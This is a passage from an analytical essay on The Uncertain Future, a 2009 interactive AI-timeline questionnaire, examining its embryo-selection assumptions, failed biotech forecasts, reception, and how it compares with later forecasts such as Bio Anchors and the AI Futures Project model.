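The guidance on B has an arithmetic error. The help text puts births at 135 million a year and the share who become researchers at 5 in 1,000, which makes 675,000 future researchers, but it gives the total as roughly 7 million. Even the correct figure fits poorly with the model's base of 100,000 researchers. If 675,000 started work each year and stayed for forty years, there would be 27 million, or 270 times that base. Users who count selected scientists in every field will therefore greatly overestimate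 the speed-up, because the program compares them with a base much smaller than world science.

The buttons for A appear to have a programming error, at least in the copied files. Each button is supposed to set the low, middle and high points of a curve, but the code labels all three values as the low point. A browser would keep only the last value, so it would set the low point to the high value and leave the middle and high points unchanged.

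### Testing the assumptions

The builders openly assume that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and large teams duplicate work. If output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the 2.2 in the example would fall to about 1.5.

Selected researchers also add to the existing workforce. If each of the 60,000 instead replaced an ordinary researcher, the rate would be 1.6. The starting age is optimistic too, since few scientists do independent work at 20. If selected researchers started at 28, only those born in 2042 or earlier would count.

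The assumption that nobody over 20 dies or retires before 2070 is less serious than it sounds, because someone conceived in 2025 would only be in their mid-forties by then. The fixed base of 100,000 is a bigger problem. If it doubled by 2050, the selected researchers in the example would speed up research by 60% instead of 120%.

The Uncertain Future applies the speed-up to the whole business-as-usual curve, "as though time were running faster". In the model, more able researchers therefore bring forward cheaper computers, better brain science and AI software, but they have no effect on catastrophes or on enhancement itself, a limitation the FAQ acknowledges. Better biologists might learn to grow eggs and sperm sooner, which would bring the next selected researchers forward, so omitting this effect makes the model's speed-up too small. They might also make engineered plagues easier to produce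 or easier to stop, so omitting that effect could make the modelled risk too low or too high.

### What happened to the biotechnology forecasts

The site offered three curves for the $1,000 genome, with medians in 2010, 2011 and 2014. The earliest represented the view of Harvard geneticist George Church, who had said in 2008 that the $1,000 genome would arrive the following year. In January 2014, Illumina announced machines that it said would sequence a genome for $1,000, but it sold them only in sets of ten or more, and most laboratories did not get that price until later in the decade. The 2014 curve came closest, although it was based on a government funding program's target rather than a forecast.

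The forecasts for eggs and sperm were much less accurate. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, an independent group of experts, expected scientists to derive human eggs and sperm from stem cells, at least in part, within 5 to 15 years. The site's FAQ wrongly gave this range as 2013 to 2018. The site's Hinxton Group button loads a curve centered on 2018, which gives a 99.8% chance of success by the end of 2026. The two other curves give 97% and 90%.

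Scientists still can't make viable human eggs or sperm from stem cells. In 2025 the developmental biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi, who had created eggs from male mice, estimated that his team was about seven years from making viable human sperm, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab*. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first human baby from stem cell-derived gametes be born?* is January 2034.

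Parents can already buy a simpler service. Quillette's *Embryo Selection* (2025) lists four companies that screen embryos from ordinary fertility treatment. The gains are far smaller because there is only one round of selection among a few embryos. In a 2013 discussion, *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, one participant calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic data then available would add less than 3 IQ points on average, though he expected larger studies to increase the gain several times over.

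The delay removes most of the effect of iterated embryo selection from the model. Suppose the $1,000 genome arrived in 2014 and selected researchers become twice as productive as ordinary ones over the next fifty years. Suppose also that adoption follows the numbers from the site's button for the bioethicist Andy Miah, which rise from 10 selected researchers a year to about 158,000 after fifty years. Selected researchers would then add about 43% to the rate of research in 2070 if scientists had been able to grow healthy eggs and sperm by 2018, but about 2% if they can't do it until 2034.

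## How the model was received and how later timeline models compare

Few people seem to have written about The Uncertain Future, and most of what survives is forum discussion. The most detailed results come from a user who took the questionnaire twice and drew wide curves, trying to cover nearly all the experts' suggested values. The program gave this user a 70% chance of neuromorphic AI by 2070, a 90% chance of AI of either kind and a 48% chance of a major disaster. The user's answer to question 6 must therefore have implied about a 67% chance of non-neuromorphic AI, since 0.70 + 0.67 − 0.70 × 0.67 is 0.90.

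In the combined result, the median date for either AI or a disaster was about 2029. The later the disruption came, the more likely it was to be AI. The user wondered whether the best policy was therefore to prevent wars and financial crises while delaying AI research. That follows only if AI would do more harm by coming early, a premise the model doesn't include. Rayhawk and colleagues had proposed a more general formalism that could have compared such policies using decision nodes, parts of a Bayes net that represent choices.

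The same user thought the questions were gross simplifications. For example, parents might select embryos for superficial qualities and so slow research down, but question 9.3 did not seem designed for that kind of pessimism. The user also suggested that small nuclear exchanges might speed research up by justifying military spending, and felt that a question about energy was missing, although question 8 covers oil shortages through Heinberg's button.

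Others could not finish. One found that each box returned to its old value when they clicked on the next, and that the explanations disappeared after about question 6. In 2013 another asked for a version that did not need Java. The released code attracted little interest, at least in the one GitHub copy that Ecosyste.ms tracks. Its owner last changed it two days after creating it in 2012, and by January 2025 it had four stars and one fork (a copy made for further development).

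A more serious criticism was that users can change the model's numbers but not its structure, so they cannot enter doubt about the model itself. Suppose the program returns 99%, but the user thinks there is a 20% chance that its structure is badly wrong and would say 50% if it were. Their overall probability should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. The critic recommended using the site as a prompt for building one's own model, in a spreadsheet or in one's head.

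Another participant in that discussion had moved their estimate from about 2055 to 2028 after listening to people who worked at the institute. This participant agreed that The Uncertain Future was inaccurate but said that it made no difference to the 2028 figure.

### Timelines research after 2009

The institute's later work on timelines mostly collected and assessed other people's predictions. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, assembled the database that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, reviewed the evidence in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he distrusted surveys because they may oversample optimists, and hardware trends because software seemed to be the main obstacle. He advised against being confident that AI would take less than 30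 years or more than a hundred. He also suggested splitting complex questions into simpler ones, as the questionnaire does.

After moving to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Muehlhauser complained in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) that virtually no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the number they disagreed about. The Uncertain Future was built to solve this problem, but it does not appear in his list of sources.

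Muehlhauser's experience also counts against their solution. When he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that people had never based their estimates on those parts, and that this might be true of his own forecasts too. If he is right, Bob could accept Jane's figure for the brain's computing power and still keep his date for AI.

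Around 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, and Carl Shulman, who had written the site's text on embryo selection, disagreed about when an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen. Yudkowsky's median date was about 2035, and Shulman's was about 2080. They were trying to work out why they differed, although Yudkowsky also said that trying to time the event was in many ways a distraction. A reader replied that the date affected how he divided resources between organizations, and suggested making the calculation explicit.

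Muehlhauser's list of developments that could upset forecasts overlaps heavily with the 2009 questions. Both cover an end to Moore's law, societal collapse, human enhancement and breakthroughs in neuroscience. His list also includes a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, which he later thought had been happening when he wrote the list in 2013. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that once AI products become valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums and attract more investment. The 2009 model can't represent this growth in investment because the leading project's budget stays the same throughout a run of history.

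The surveys that came to dominate the field also left out the risk of catastrophe, which the questionnaire had included. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked highly cited AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human jobs, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2050. This corresponds to the business-as-usual part of the 2009 model. If we add the catastrophe risks from Hellman's and Rees's buttons, which leave a 55% chance of reaching 2050 without a disaster, the 50% becomes between 27% and 50%, depending on how often AI arrives before the disaster.

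The wording of a survey can matter even more. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. Most said 10% or less, which at a steady pace implies about two centuries in total. Surveys that ask directly for a date usually give a median around the middle of this century. Splitting up the question can therefore change the answer by more than a hundred years, though Hanson's result doesn't show which answer is better.

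*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* also gives a reason to be careful with the site's expert buttons, many of which are based on interpretations of public statements. People are more likely to publish exciting predictions, and a rough comparison found that similar groups gave dates up to 23 years later in surveys than in public statements.

Later catalogs of forecasts mostly omit the project. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an unfinished wiki page, has no entries between 2001 and 2011. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* also omits it, but with good reason, since the list includes only works that give a date and the project is a questionnaire that leaves the date to its users.

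### Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, is the later model that most resembles the neuromorphic route. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

Like the 2009 model, Bio Anchors compares the computing that a project can afford with the computing that AI needs, but the quantities differ:

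| | The Uncertain Future | Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | Operations per second to run a copy of a brain | Total operations to train an AI system |
| Change in that need | None during a run of history | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Money | Fixed during a run | Grows over time |
| Knowledge | Brain science has its own arrival date | No separate date |
| Catastrophes and enhanced researchers | Included | Left out |

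Training usually takes far more computing than running the finished system for a second. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 in thirty years, which is roughly a billion seconds. Cotra used this total as one of her "anchors", or reference points for how much computing training takes. Her highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, represents all the computing that animal brains did during evolution. Other anchors start from the size of the human genome, or from the size of a neural network comparable to a brain and the amount of data needed to train it.

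She assigned a weight to each anchor and combined them into one probability distribution over the computing needed with 2020 algorithms. She then projected better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the largest project could afford the necessary computing by then. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

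Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed influential timelines and divided them into those based on an explicit model and those based on judgment. In practice the two overlap, because using a model also takes judgment. Cotra had to judge how much weight to give each anchor, just as a user of the 2009 site has to judge in how much detail a simulation must copy the brain.

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the report and concluded that Cotra had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Only one study of the rate existed at the time, and she had adjusted its figure downward. Alexander thought adjusting it upward would still have produced too late a date. He found most of the other inputs roughly correct.

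A small difference in this rate has a large effect. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every two and a half years, it falls 16-fold in a decade, but if they halve it every year, it falls about 1,000-fold. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, hardware progress takes fifteen years to make up that 64-fold difference. Alexander's finding is an even stronger objection to the hardware calculation in The Uncertain Future, where the rate is zero.

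One critic doubted that a single bad input explained the error. The critic suggested that Cotra might have been under social pressure to reach a respectable date, and that she might have changed something else if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a faster rate. Alexander disagreed, because she had so little evidence to choose from on the most important input. The Uncertain Future is at least as open to this kind of adjustment. In the worked example for 2030, switching from Kurzweil's button to Bostrom's for the brain's computing power changed the chance of neuromorphic AI from 33% to 4%, so a user who disliked one result could easily get another.

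Cotra's model is similar to the earlier one, but that does not show that she drew on it, and neither she nor anyone else appears to have said that she did. Both models belong to an older tradition of forecasting AI from hardware trends. About half of the 21 analyses listed by AI Impacts rely largely on such trends, starting with a 1978 forecast by Moravec. Muehlhauser credits MIRI and others with forecasting work that AI Impacts later built on, but he does not name the questionnaire.

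### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based estimates

Yudkowsky attacked this whole tradition in 2021, though he had once belonged to it. In 1996 he calculated from hardware trends that a singularity would come in 2021. His later critique includes an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2010, but no one had built human-level AI.

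In Yudkowsky's view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about intelligence and how much computing AI needs at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. The less researchers understand, the more computing they need, and nobody knows how much more. Yudkowsky compared the brain-based method to noting that a brain uses about 20 watts and expecting AI as soon as computers can draw 20 watts.

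He was confident that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A fast chip can imitate many slow parallel steps by running them one after another, but many slow processors can't always imitate a long chain of steps that depend on one another. He also estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. That is weaker evidence, because a system can waste energy without performing unnecessary operations.

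Muehlhauser had made part of the same argument five years earlier. He wrote that good algorithms can compensate for weak hardware and that every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software was based on gut feeling. He therefore gave hardware extrapolations very little weight.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Bio Anchors is more useful for setting bounds on the date than for picking a year. Even if researchers never find an elegant design, they may eventually afford enough computing to find a workable one by training. This answers the objection that AI need not resemble a brain, since a design that needs less computing would only bring the date forward. But the argument assumes that training can replace understanding and that the largest anchors are large enough.

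The objection applies only partly to the 2009 model. Its neuromorphic route requires a copy of the brain, so the brain's computing power matters there. Yudkowsky himself allows that uploading a particular person might require a very detailed simulation. The model also has a separate date for brain science, so hardware alone never produces AI. But in the model, learning more about the brain never reduces the hardware needed, although in practice neuroscientists who understood the brain better could leave out more of its detail.

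The non-neuromorphic route avoids the brain comparison unless the user reintroduces it, for example by using the button based on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. In the worked example for 2030, removing the neuromorphic route lowers the combined probability from 54% to 31%, the figure from Bostrom's curve. A user who accepts Yudkowsky's objection therefore still gets a forecast, but it is only the curve they drew for question 6, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can predict the timing of new inventions more than about two years ahead.

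### AI that speeds up AI research

In The Uncertain Future, the only researchers who get faster are enhanced humans. The AI Futures Project, a small research group whose team includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has an interactive model in which AI itself does more and more of the research. The group also publishes its members' probabilities for when AIs will fully automate software engineering. That is a narrower milestone than human-level AI, so we can't compare those probabilities directly with results from the 2009 site.

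The version the group released at the end of 2025 has three stages. AI first learns to do all the coding at a leading AI company. It then acquires what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, until it can replace the human researchers as well. In the last stage, the AI improves its successors until they far exceed human ability. At each stage, better AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which produces better AI. The limited supply of computing for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow this loop.

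A loop like this could more than halve the time to human-level AI. Suppose human-level AI would take twenty years at a constant pace of research. If AI tools double the pace each time researchers finish another quarter of the work, the four quarters take 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6 years, or just over nine in total. Selected embryos have no effect on this timescale, because in the 2009 model they don't start work for twenty years.

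A 2009 user could imitate the speed-up by raising the multiplier for "other forms of enhancement" in question 9.5, which applies to everyone's productivity. But the user sets the multiplier's path in advance, so it would be the same in histories where AI progressed quickly as in those where AI made no progress.

The later model also has measurements that the 2009 builders lacked. Researchers now measure the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In February 2026 Alexander, who had helped write the group's scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that AI matched people on tasks of about six hours and that this length was doubling every five months. At that rate, twelve more doublings would take five years and bring the length to about 24,600 hours, or roughly twelve years of full-time work. Whether the trend will continue that far is still a matter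 of judgment.

Other inputs need judgment too. Critics of the forecast behind *AI 2027* objected to how the forecasters fitted a curve to benchmark scores. The forecasters defended the curve's upper limit as a reasonable estimate of the best possible score, but agreed that a graph they had posted did not closely represent a typical run of the model.

The group does not appear to have credited The Uncertain Future as a source for its model. Both models let visitors change the assumptions, but this feature is too common on forecasting websites to show influence.

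### From dates to outcomes

The 2009 model left out what AI would do after it arrived. *Singularity Possibilities Map*, a more recent questionnaire, also covers that. Users answer about 20 questions on AI's abilities, alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), governance and power. They are then assigned one of 28 futures, from shared abundance to the collapse of civilization, with a timeline of events and a description of how those events would affect someone in their profession.

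Rayhawk and his co-authors wanted to move people away from single stories, although a personal story is easier to remember than a probability curve. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* is closer to their 2009 approach. Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should spread their efforts across early and late dates.

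Another website also uses probabilities but has no dates. Users move sliders on a flowchart to set the chance of each step, and the program calculates the chances of good, ambiguous and disastrous outcomes. One visitor got an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good future, while their own estimates were 10% and 88%. They suspected that the flowchart lacked a few important paths, and planned to work out where it differed from their view.
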